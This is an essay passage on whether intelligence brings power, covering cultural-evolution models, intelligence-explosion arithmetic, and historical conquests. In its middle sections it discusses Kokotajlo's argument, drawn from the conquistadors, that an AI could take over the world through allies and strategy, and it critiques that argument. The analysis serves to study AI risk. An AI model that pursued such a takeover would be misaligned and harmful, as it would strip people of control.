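Much of this follows from arithmetic. A loss removes one skill and any other event adds at most one, so the stock can't keep growing if more than half of the events are losses. This creates a threshold at a loss rate of 0.5, whatever the skills are. At 0.4, there are up to 60 gains for every 40 losses, which adds as many as 1,000 skills over 5,000 steps. Invention was also bound to matter little when a group had only ten simple skills to invent, though doubling that number gave similar results. Lewis and Laland acknowledge that their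 model doesn't let anyone invent a complex skill from scratch.

A more intelligent population might lose fewer skills or create more of them, and either would help it across this threshold. A very inventive group could cross it despite being forgetful, as could an unimaginative group that copied accurately. When Lewis and Laland let the four rates vary independently, the loss rate still had the strongest influence, alone and in combination with the others. But they noted that nobody had estimated typical fidelity in different species, so it wasn't possible to say how far below the threshold chimpanzees are.

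### How many learners a difficult skill needs

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, treats skill as a matter of degree and derives a threshold for the number of people. In his model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation, such as the best maker of fishing nets. Most end up less skilled than that person, but occasionally someone does better through luck or a successful experiment. The next generation copies the best of them, so the group improves if its best learner is far enough ahead to make up for the usual losses in copying.

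Two numbers describe the copying. The first, a, is how far the most common result falls below the skill of the person copied. The second, b, is how widely the results vary. Henrich assumes that they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The best of N people is then, on average, b × ln N above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average copy falls short by a − 0.577b, where 0.577 is a constant that comes from the shape of the curve. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in each generation:

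change in mean skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Mean skill rises if N is greater than exp(a/b − 0.577) and falls if N is smaller. The ratio a/b measures how hard the skill is to learn. Henrich (2006) later explained that "skill" also covers knowledge.

| Difficulty (a/b) | Learners needed to keep the skill | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
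| 5 | about 83 | +3.9b | +2.3b |
| 7 | about 620 | +1.9b | +0.3b |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.9b | −0.7b |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.1b | −1.7b |

If the pool shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800, a skill of difficulty 8 goes from improving to decaying, while one of difficulty 5 still improves, but more slowly. Henrich expects the decay to stop when people are left with a simpler technique that the smaller group can sustain. More varied mistakes (a larger b) help in this model because they bring more lucky improvements.

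Population size enters the formula only as a logarithm, so better learning can replace a great many people. A population whose members copied well enough to lower a skill's difficulty, a/b, from 8 to 5 could keep the skill with a twentieth as many learners. This gives some support to the compensation claim, that a lead in intelligence can make up for a large deficit in numbers. But the support applies to keeping a skill, not to winning a conflict, and it depends on how much intelligence lowers a/b. Henrich hoped that archaeologists could estimate a and b for particular tools by experiment. Without such estimates, the formula shows how the threshold changes with a/b but can't give its value.

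### What happened in Tasmania?

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans arrived. Henrich excludes children and older people and assumes that men and women learned different crafts, so he counts about 800 potential learners for each craft.

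European observers recorded only about two dozen kinds of tool in Tasmania. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and snug possum-skin cloaks. Tasmanians may never have had some of these, but Henrich argues that they lost others. At Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen 4,000 years ago, and then bone tools disappear. Fish bones disappear from the island's archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them. Stone tools meanwhile became slightly finer, as the model predicts for skills that are easier to learn.

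None of this requires a difference in intelligence, since Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities. Climate doesn't explain much either. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is colder than Tasmania, but its people made bone-tipped arrows using a process with fourteen steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland, and their equipment for getting food was about as simple as the Tasmanians'.

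Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and this account of Tasmania. They argue that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best craftsman on the island. In their simulations, population size had no effect on skill when everyone learned only from a parent or copied whatever was most common. They also point out that a group with fewer gifted learners need not give up a skill. Its members could practise more, trade, or accept a catch of 90 fish instead of 100, especially if there are fewer people to feed.

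Their most damaging objection is that, if the model is right, Tasmanians should have lost the hard skills first. Bone points are the only type of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and a person could make one by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. They went on weaving baskets, building bark canoes and mining ochre, all of which look harder. Henrich partly answers this by suggesting that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, so the skill that decayed may have been tailoring. The fishing evidence is also uncertain, because the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich accepts that possibility and says the argument doesn't depend on fishing.

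Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied the same year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the 2004 paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If people copy the best person only a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the threshold stays the same. It disappears only if nobody ever copies others for their skill, which is hard to believe. Aka foragers in Central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters as well as from their parents. Laboratory experiments also support the mechanism. Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to sixteen people make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at preserving the more complicated design.

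The two sides also disagree about what counts as a population. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with other explanations for how complex a society's tools are. Two supported the population theory and six did not. Most of the six found that tools were more complex where the environment was riskier. Henrich and colleagues object that those studies counted the members of each group, while the theory is about everyone who shares information, including neighbours. The objection is fair, but it could excuse any failed prediction unless someone measures contact between groups independently. Primatologists have done something similar with wild apes. Carel van Schaik and colleagues reported in 2003 that the variety of a group's traditions depends on how often its members associate with others beyond their close kin, not on how scarce food is.

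Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian case for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. The case is therefore weak evidence that isolation can destroy difficult skills. The Polar Inuit, who lost their kayaks and bows after an epidemic, are a clearer example. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* calls the general theory "prominent yet highly debated" and cites research suggesting that it may work better for farming societies than for hunter-gatherers.

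### Why the first steps are hard

In the models of Enquist, Lewis, Laland and Henrich, the learner's abilities are fixed. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues let those abilities evolve in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018). In their simulation, a larger brain is harder to maintain but can hold more knowledge, which helps an animal survive. Animals get knowledge by working things out or by learning from others, and both brain size and the tendency to learn from others are heritable. Knowledge also lets a place support more animals, so there are more of them to learn from, which makes a larger brain more worthwhile.

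Under most conditions this feedback fades out and brains settle at a moderate size, but within a narrow range of conditions it becomes a runaway process in which brains, groups and knowledge keep growing together. Fidelity matters most here, but the process also needs animals that are already fairly good at working things out, a rich environment where knowledge is useful, and a mating system in which no small group of individuals has nearly all the offspring.

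The required fidelity depends on how the population learns at the start. If most animals already learn from each other, large brains and heavy social learning evolve under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeds 0.85. If most start out learning alone, which is more plausible, the threshold is close to 1. Muthukrishna and colleagues caution that these figures may be too high because they deliberately made conditions hard for social learning. Even so, there is no single threshold, because populations with the same fidelity can evolve differently if their histories differ.

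Boyd and Richerson had explained why in 1996. Learning complicated things from others probably requires burdensome mental equipment. When an animal with that equipment first appears, its companions know only what each of them could find out alone, so it has nothing special to learn. Suppose the equipment reduces an animal's offspring by 2 percent but saves effort that increases them by 1 percent. Natural selection then removes it. In a population where everyone has the equipment and several generations have added to what there is to learn, the benefit might be 20 percent, and selection would strongly preserve the equipment. Because the ability is valuable only after it is common, it has no obvious way to become common.

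Biologists call this a fitness valley. Boyd and Richerson suggested that our ancestors crossed it by accident, because an ability that had evolved for some other purpose, such as predicting what companions would do, also helped them learn from those companions. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) describes a further obstacle. In its model, faithful copying evolves when learning alone is demanding and infrequent, and it is more robust when skills are simple and problems are easy, even though a species most needs accumulated culture for complex skills.

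The fitness valley could explain why chimpanzees never developed technology, even if they are only slightly less capable of it than the first hominins were. It also weakens the argument that human success implies a high intelligence threshold. A species could be intelligent enough to benefit from cumulative culture and still never develop it, because every intermediate step lowers fitness.

### When improvements lead to more improvements

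Good's intelligence explosion requires yields that don't shrink from round to round. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates this condition with k, a number from nuclear physics. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms, and k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron.

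If one improvement leads to k further improvements, those lead to k² more, and the total is 1 + k + k² + …. When k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k), which is 2 at k = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. When k is 1 or above, the total has no limit. The philosopher David Chalmers described the same condition as a "proportionality thesis", in which a given increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

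The total does not measure speed. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first artificial chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006. At that value, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,150 rounds, which took two minutes. The reaction was that slow because a small fraction of the neutrons arrived late, and without them k would have been 0.9946. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, self-improvement with k above 1 could take minutes or centuries, depending on whether each round involves editing software or building a chip factory.

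Yudkowsky describes three views about k for intelligence. In the first, k is well below 1 because problems get exponentially harder. If a million units of thinking raise performance by the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8, then adding those 13.8 units to the next round of thinking raises performance by only about another 0.00001. In the second, which he roughly attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, k is slightly above 1, as in the world economy, where many people's discoveries have long fed steady growth. Yudkowsky leans towards the third, in which k is well above 1, because people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI could.

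Fermi could calculate in advance which layer of uranium would make his pile self-sustaining because he understood how neutrons behave. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands thinking well enough to make such a calculation for an AI, and says he uses the uranium comparison as an illustration, not an argument.

The value k measures the return on intelligence, not its level, and may change as a system improves. Suppose k starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.1 in each round as the easy improvements run out. The rounds produce more improvements at first, then fewer, and the process stops after a total of about 27. If k instead stayed at 0.99, each round would produce fewer improvements than the last, but the total would eventually reach about 100. Crossing 1 therefore matters only if k stays above 1, and even unlimited improvement would not by itself show that the system could overcome people who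 wanted to stop it.

### A threshold without opponents

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a broader threshold, the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A singleton is a single decision-making power with no rivals, such as a world government or one dominant AI. Bostrom calls it wise if it is patient and careful about risks to its own survival. A wise singleton exceeds the threshold if its abilities would let it eventually settle and reshape a large part of the reachable universe, assuming it faced no intelligent opposition.

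A species below the threshold might make a few tools and then stagnate or die out, while above it each advance makes further advances possible, and the singleton has as much time as it needs. Bostrom thinks the threshold is quite low. He argues that humanity's present abilities would be enough if people were united and patient, since they could put off dangerous technologies until they had become wiser.

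The threshold applies to a whole set of abilities, including intelligence, technology and the means to act on the world. Nobody can measure these abilities together directly, and the best evidence that someone had crossed the threshold would be their eventual success. Bostrom's definition also assumes away most of the factors that intelligence is supposed to outweigh, including rivals, impatience and recklessness. A party could therefore be far above the threshold and still lose a war to a neighbour with more soldiers.

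In the other models, too, nobody is trying to defeat Enquist's learners, Henrich's net-makers or Yudkowsky's self-improving machines. To define a threshold for winning, a model must include at least two competing parties. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki's model of how modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals does, but the decisive lead in it was in culture, not in intelligence.

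## Have differences in intelligence decided contests between human societies?

In many historical contests, a few people overcame many. Some writers on AI cite such conquests to show that a small party with a modest advantage can take over a large society. But nobody measured the intelligence of the two sides in any of these conquests, and anyone who infers it from the outcome repeats Wallace's mistake. Conquests can show how technology, organisation, disease and knowledge help one side win, but they are not evidence of inborn differences between peoples.

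### How the Aztec and Inca empires fell

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The Mexica, who led the Aztec empire, had at least 200,000 people in their island capital, Tenochtitlan, and collected tribute from several million people. Thirteen years later, Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 men. Some of the figures below are rough, especially those for local allies.

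| | Aztec empire | Inca empire |
|---|---|---|
| First Spanish force | About 500 men and 15 horses | 168 men, 62 of them mounted |
| Political divisions | Tlaxcala was at war with the Mexica, and subject cities resented paying tribute | The emperor Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother |
| Epidemic | Smallpox from spring 1520, before the final siege | Disputed disease in the 1520s, before the invasion |
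| Worst Spanish setback | Expulsion from Tenochtitlan, June 1520 | Ten-month siege of Cuzco, 1536–37 |
| Fall of the capital | August 1521, to about 900 Spaniards and at least 50,000 allies | November 1533, to about 300 Spaniards and perhaps 40,000 allies |

The Mexica let Cortés into Tenochtitlan in November 1519. The following June, after Spanish soldiers massacred dancers at a religious festival, the Mexica drove the Spaniards out and killed between 400 and 600 of them. Cortés regrouped in Tlaxcala, had thirteen boats built to control the lake around the capital, and besieged the city the next spring.

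Pizarro invited the Inca emperor Atahualpa to a meeting in the town of Cajamarca. Atahualpa came with several thousand mostly unarmed attendants. Pizarro's men, hiding around the square, killed many of the attendants and captured Atahualpa. They gave orders through him for eight months and then executed him. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards later installed as a puppet emperor, rebelled in 1536 and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. An independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

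*Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) treats technology as central to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Mexica archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spanish gunner, but their arrows rarely got through metal armour, whereas crossbow bolts and bullets went through cotton armour. Three horses could turn a fight the Spaniards were losing into a rout of their opponents. Ships mattered even more, because they kept bringing men, horses and gunpowder. Spaniards could also read printed reports about the Americas, while Moctezuma, the Mexica ruler, had sages search their libraries for any record of the strangers and learned almost nothing.

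Townsend denies that any of this reflects a difference in intelligence, and the way the Mexica fought supports her. They learned to zigzag their canoes so that gunners couldn't aim at them. They made extra-long spears to use against horsemen and lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. When they captured a cannon, they realised they had neither the ammunition nor the expertise to use it, so they sank it in the lake, where the Spaniards couldn't recover it. The Spaniards, meanwhile, built a catapult that missed the city's defenders.

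### How large an advantage did the conquerors need?

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, uses these conquests to argue that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. Many people assume it would need that much power, which would seem to require almost godlike technology. Kokotajlo writes that the conquistadors had a minuscule share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and fought among themselves. Cortés had sailed without permission and had to defeat a Spanish army that came to arrest him.

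Kokotajlo adds a third case to show that Mexico and Peru were not flukes. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. No epidemic helped him, and his opponents also had gunpowder and, in several battles, more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo thinks better equipment can't fully explain the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and left. It is also unlikely that one corner of Europe produced several military geniuses at once. He suggests that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had gained from earlier invasions. Before reading a long history of the conquests, he recorded forecasts of what he would find, and later scored them in *predictions questions about conquistadors*.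 He marked correct his forecast that Pizarro had learned from Cortés, whom Pizarro interviewed before setting out. The Incas had heard nothing about the fall of the Aztecs.

In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process. People tend to obey whoever they expect others to obey, so each victory brings allies for the next battle. This resembles the case in which an advantage speeds up growth. Cortés's side grew from about 500 fighters to more than 50,000 in two years, a continuously compounded rate of about 2.3 a year. A side whose growth rate exceeded its rival's by that much would make up a thousandfold deficit in three years.

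But nearly all of that growth came from people who had their own reasons for fighting. About 98 percent of the army that took Tenochtitlan was local, so it is misleading to picture 500 men overpowering millions.

### Who conquered whom?

Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent books in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* and thinks historians have spent too long asking how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires. Most of the books are instead about why so many different people joined forces, and they give less weight to technology and disease. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues that local people saw the fighting as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role.

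Kokotajlo accepts that the allies were essential, so the disagreement is mainly about who was using whom. Tlaxcala's leaders wanted to bring down Tenochtitlan and succeeded, but the Spaniards ended up ruling the region. Townsend attributes this to the Spaniards' equipment, which helped them win and keep allies. Tlaxcala fought the Spaniards at first and made peace after Cortés burned more than ten villages. During the final siege, many allies left after the Mexica captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards. By Cortés's account, the allies returned once another ship had brought gunpowder and crossbows.

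Tlaxcala had resisted the Mexica for decades without defeating them, and the Mexica had driven the Spaniards out in 1520. Tlaxcala and the Spaniards, with other allies, then took the Mexica capital within fourteen months. If neither could have won alone, it makes little sense to divide the credit between Spanish technology and local manpower.

The role of disease is harder to assess. In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett argued that Old World diseases were the main cause of the conquests. As evidence, he pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, and that people there had immunity to those diseases.

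Kokotajlo replied that smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that disease didn't help Albuquerque at all. He also argued that even a 90 percent loss of strength would not change his conclusion much. A force that could have beaten a society 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size. Barnett countered that a society losing nine tenths of its people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by much more than nine tenths.

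The Mexican records partly support both of them. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, concludes that the epidemic of 1520 was several times worse than smallpox in Europe but killed less than half the population. Those deaths alone could not have offset the Mexica's advantage in numbers over Cortés's men. But the epidemic also killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, only eighty days into his reign. New Mexica rulers usually secured the loyalty of subject towns by raiding them. His young successor, Cuauhtemoc, had no chance to do so before Cortés began winning those towns over one by one. Much of the damage from disease was therefore political, as Barnett's argument implies, even though far less than nine tenths of the population died.

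Kokotajlo first responded to this criticism by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the limit after reading several histories. One of his reasons was that Cortés had ruled Mexico for months before smallpox arrived. Townsend gives good reasons to doubt this. The claim comes from Cortés, who needed to persuade the Spanish king that Moctezuma had submitted voluntarily. She thinks Cortés was a guest in the city until about April 1520 and seized Moctezuma only when the rival Spanish army landed.

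In Peru, even the identity of the disease is uncertain. Smallpox is usually said to have killed the emperor Huayna Capac and so set off the civil war. McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013), in *Why Blame Smallpox?*, question that diagnosis, and Kiracofe and Marr (2003) argue that the epidemic was bartonellosis, a bacterial infection native to the Andes. If it was bartonellosis, Europeans did not bring the disease that divided the empire, and Pizarro was lucky in his timing.

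### When the better-armed side lost

Famous conquests are a biased sample because failed expeditions left fewer stories. Pedro de Alvarado was an experienced commander who had been one of Cortés's captains and had fought in Guatemala. In 1534 he set out to take the northern part of the Inca empire. According to Dyck's review, his expedition made a disastrous crossing of the snowbound Andes and found that rival Spaniards had got there first.

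Knowledge of the enemy could also help the other side. The New York Review of Books describes how Paquiquineo spent years among the Spaniards before they sent him to Virginia in 1570 as translator for a Jesuit mission. After the ships left, he led an attack that killed all but one of the Europeans, and King Philip II cancelled further exploration of that coast. The mission was small and had no soldiers, so its defeat is weak evidence about the value of Spanish weapons.

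The Mapuche of southern Chile are a much better test. Their leader Lautaro had been a servant of the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, and seen how cavalry fought. His forces killed Valdivia in 1553. The Mapuche took up riding, and in a rising that began in 1598 they destroyed or emptied every Spanish city on the mainland south of the Biobío River. Spain recognised the river as a border in 1641. The Mapuche remained independent until the Chilean army defeated them in the 1880s.

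The Mapuche were far less numerous than the Incas and had no better weapons when the war began. But they had no emperor or capital for the Spanish to capture. One of Kokotajlo's critics makes a similar point about the Maya, whose many small states proved harder to conquer than the Aztec empire. The Mapuche also had decades to learn, and the technological lead that decided the war in Mexico within two years shrank in Chile as they copied Spanish technology.

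These cases show that a group can gain a decisive advantage without being shown to have higher individual intelligence, and without starting out stronger than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might give an AI the kind of advantage that experience gave the Spaniards. That is possible, but the conquests aren't evidence for it, because nobody has shown that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered.

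### Is technology stored intelligence?

Someone could reply that the Spaniards did have a lead in intelligence, stored in their technology. People had to work out how to make steel, breed warhorses and navigate out of sight of land. A soldier benefits from the thinking that went into his sword, even if he could never have done it himself.

If we accept this, the Spaniards had access to more collective intelligence than the Mexica or the Incas, but most of it came from other peoples. Gunpowder and the compass came from China, and people on the Eurasian steppe had domesticated the horse. Pizarro, who could not read, benefited from belonging to a network of societies that stretched across Eurasia and had been exchanging inventions for thousands of years.

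A larger store of knowledge also doesn't imply that the people who built it were cleverer. Townsend draws on Jared Diamond's explanation of why Eurasian technology was ahead. The Fertile Crescent had wild wheat and peas, which were rich in protein and worth farming full-time. Mexico had teosinte, a grass with tiny bunches of seeds, and people took millennia to breed it into maize. Settled farming therefore began later there, and so did the larger populations and faster invention that came with it. Wild horses died out in the Americas about 10,000 years ago, so nobody there could domesticate them.

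Suppose two equally intelligent societies each increase their useful knowledge by 0.05 percent a year, but one starts 3,000 years earlier. When they meet, the society that started earlier knows about four and a half times as much as the other.

Under this interpretation, the conquests offer some support for the compensation claim as applied to collective intelligence. A lead in accumulated knowledge can help a small party overcome a much larger one, at least if it finds allies. The conquests are not evidence of what a single very intelligent mind could do without such knowledge. Rivals can also acquire accumulated knowledge more easily than they can acquire a person's own ability. The Mapuche, for example, learned to ride Spanish horses. The Mexica had less success when they apparently forced captured crossbowmen to shoot for them or teach them, and the arrows went astray.

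Some advantages can't sensibly be called stored intelligence. Many Spaniards, for example, were immune to smallpox because they had survived it as children, an advantage nobody had invented. If every advantage counted as intelligence, the more intelligent side would win by definition. The same problem arises when "intelligence" means whatever lets an agent achieve its goals.

### Do countries with higher test scores grow faster?

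Modern economies, unlike the conquests, have been measured. In a 2012 paper, the economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared the growth of 50 countries between 1960 and 2000 with their students' results on international maths and science tests. A country that scored one standard deviation higher grew roughly 2 percentage points a year faster. One standard deviation is about the gap between an average student and one who outscores 84 percent of the others. After forty years, the faster growth would make a country more than twice as rich as one that started at the same level. Starting income and years of schooling together explained about a quarter of the differences in growth, and adding test scores raised this to nearly three quarters.

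These tests measure what students have learned, which is related to intelligence but not the same thing. The estimate also fell to about 1.3 points when Hanushek and Woessmann either left out East Asia or accounted for openness to trade and secure property rights.

Growth may also raise test scores, since richer countries can afford better schools, food and medicine. Hanushek and Woessmann tested this by looking at immigrants in the United States. Among immigrants who had gone to school in their home countries, those from countries with higher test scores earned more. Among immigrants from the same countries who had gone to school in America, there was no such pattern. This suggests that the skills schools teach raise earnings, and it counts against ancestry as the explanation. But it doesn't show that the effect on national growth is as large as they estimated. In 2017, Hikaru Komatsu and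 Jeremy Rappleye found that test scores predicted growth much less well in the decades after the tests than in the period Hanushek and Woessmann had used.

In *Hive Mind* (2015), the economist Garett Jones makes the bolder claim that a nation's average IQ matters much more to its people than their own IQ. Within the United States, one extra IQ point goes with about 1 percent higher wages, while across countries, one extra point in the national average goes with about 6 percent higher output per worker. At those rates, a ten-point difference corresponds to about 10 percent higher pay for an individual and about 79 percent higher output per worker for a country.

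Jones thinks this is because intelligence benefits other people. He says groups with higher scores save more, cooperate more in repeated games and support better economic policies. Skilled workers are also more productive alongside other skilled workers, especially when one person's mistake can ruin the whole product. This is plausible, and it would make intelligence valuable mainly as a property of groups. But we would also expect the difference between 1 percent and 6 percent if wealth raises test scores, or if good government raises both. Jones's comparisons also rely partly on data with serious problems.

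### The trouble with national IQs

Much of the research on national IQ uses figures that the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen began compiling. *Nations and intelligence* explains that they used published studies, international student assessments and other methods, and that their estimates have been widely criticized. *Average IQ by Country*, published by Riot IQ, a company that sells IQ tests, reports that the 2019 version contains measured figures for 131 countries and extrapolated figures for another 72. Angola's figure comes from 19 people, and Eritrea's from children in orphanages.

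Sear (2023), in *The persistence of eugenics in mainstream journals highlights major gaps in research*, objects that journals regularly publish papers claiming that the average person in sub-Saharan Africa is on the verge of intellectual impairment. That is not a credible description of hundreds of millions of people who farm, trade and often speak several languages. A 2010 systematic review of the African studies by Jelte Wicherts and colleagues found an average IQ of about 82, while Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70, so the choice of samples alone made a difference of more than ten points. Sear has asked journals to retract papers that use Lynn's database, and Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* reports two retractions so far.

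These faults add bias as well as random noise. If the samples from poor countries include too many sick or unschooled children, the database will exaggerate the link between IQ and wealth. Extrapolated scores also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If a compiler estimates a missing score from neighbouring countries, which tend to have similar incomes, the estimate looks like another example of the pattern but adds no information.

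Warne (2022) criticises Sear's position but agrees that national scores are not evidence about innate ability. Differences between countries may come from schooling, problems with the tests or unfamiliarity with the kind of question. A 2018 review by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. Health also affects IQ. James Feyrer and colleagues estimated in 2017 that adding iodine to American salt, which began in the 1920s, raised IQ by about 15 points in the most iodine-deficient quarter of the population.

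Scores have also risen much faster than genes could change. Dutch conscripts gained about 20 points on one reasoning test between 1952 and 1982. The demographer Lyman Stone notes that Singapore's scores in the national IQ database rise from 97 to 123 and Hong Kong's from 105 to 114. Either these measurements contain huge errors or average scores can change a great deal within a few generations, so a single number for each country is a poor measure of any permanent trait.

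Better schooling and health probably help economies grow by improving the skills that tests measure, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence does not support the claim that fixed differences in intelligence explain which nations are rich. This research has not found a threshold either, but Hanushek and Woessmann's main estimates could easily miss one because they assume that an extra point has the same effect at every level. When they looked separately at the share of students who reached a basic standard and the share who did exceptionally well, both were associated with faster growth. A country with a growth lead of 2 percentage points a year would take about 345 years to make up a thousandfold deficit, and other countries can raise their own skills long before then by building schools and adding iodine to salt.

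## How much power does intelligence bring an individual?

Comparing people within a country is a better test of what intelligence does for an individual than comparing countries, which also differ in schools, health and wealth. Grace thinks intelligence gives people an advantage but rarely overwhelms money, allies and position. People with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 percent of the population, apparently earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are somewhat smarter than average, but Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2 percent on IQ tests, is not "a major force in the world".

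Grace also notices that many people who get rich and famous through mental ability do so by displaying it, as comedians and songwriters do. Engineers and scientists, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, become rich or famous less often. If intelligence were so useful for strategy, she would expect using it that way to bring at least as much wealth and fame as displaying it, though she allows that entertainment may just be a field where a few people get most of the rewards.

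Mensa is one of the weaker examples. Its members share little besides a test score, so we shouldn't expect them to act together. Earnings and elected office are better evidence, and researchers have measured both on a very large scale.

### Executives and politicians

For decades, nearly every Swedish man took a military test at about 18. It measured reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding on a scale from 1 to 9. A psychologist also interviewed each man and scored traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Researchers can link these scores to what the men did later.

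*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used the scores of 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The median head of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) outscored 83 percent of men on the cognitive test, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. He outscored 92 percent in the interview and was taller than 74 percent. In predicting who became a chief executive, the interview had a weight of 58 percent, the cognitive test 31 percent and height 12 percent. By these weights, an extra centimetre of height counted as much as about 0.9 IQ points.

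A commenter under Grace's essay suggested that most very high earners have IQs above 130, a range few studies cover. That seems wrong for Swedish executives, since only 17 percent of the heads of large companies were in the top 4 percent of the population, which means an IQ of about 126 or higher.

Even so, men in the top 4 percent were about five times as likely as other men to reach such a job. Almost none of them did, because there are so few of these jobs. The figures imply that roughly 145 of the 1.3 million men ran a large company during the seven years of the study. The rate was about 1 in 9,000 overall and about 1 in 2,000 among the top scorers.

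Ability explains even less of what these executives earn. They made about 12 times as much as the general population, and differences in all three traits accounted for only a tenth of that gap on a log scale. For doctors, lawyers and engineers, the traits accounted for about a quarter of a much smaller gap. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company. Many of them were managers too, so a lack of interest in business can't fully explain why they didn't run large companies.

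Politicians show a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covers about 50,000 people elected in Sweden between 1982 and 2010, and includes military cognitive test scores for the men born from 1951 to 1980. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament about 0.84, or roughly 10 and 13 IQ points. Swedish mayors have real power, since local governments spend about a quarter of the country's GDP.

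Grace describes the distribution for politicians as a slightly shifted curve, which understates the difference. If members of parliament vary in ability as much as everyone else, a shift of 0.84 standard deviations means that about 12 percent of them have an IQ above 130, compared with 2.3 percent of the population.

Family advantages don't explain this well. Elected politicians also outscored their own siblings, and that gap was 70 percent as large as the gap between politicians and the population. Their fathers' incomes were close to the population's, whereas doctors' fathers were much richer. Intelligence seems to have mattered more than family money in winning office, though Sweden is unusually equal and its parties pay for most campaigning.

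But the cleverest group did not hold the most power. Among the professions Dal Bó and colleagues compared, doctors had the highest cognitive scores, ahead of mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Academic economists and political scientists came next, but had some of the lowest leadership scores.

### Are the highest earners the cleverest?

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used the same military test to measure men's intelligence at each level of pay. It followed the wages of 59,000 Swedish men for eleven years around age 40. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

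Keuschnigg and colleagues think family background and luck determine who gets from a good income to an enormous one. The blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a simulation by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu that shows how luck could have this effect. Simulated people of varying skill go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. Those who end up with the most successes are, on average, less skilled than those who did moderately well. An extreme result requires a lucky start, and most of the people who start luckily are only fairly skilled, because such people are common.

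Intelligence can keep raising a person's chances of success at the highest levels even if most successful people are not exceptionally intelligent. Suppose 1,000 people are exceptionally able and each has a 5 percent chance of becoming a top earner, while 20,000 are fairly able and each has a 1 percent chance. The top earners would include about 50 exceptionally able people and 200 fairly able ones. Four fifths of this group would be only fairly able, even though an exceptionally able person is five times as likely to become a top earner.

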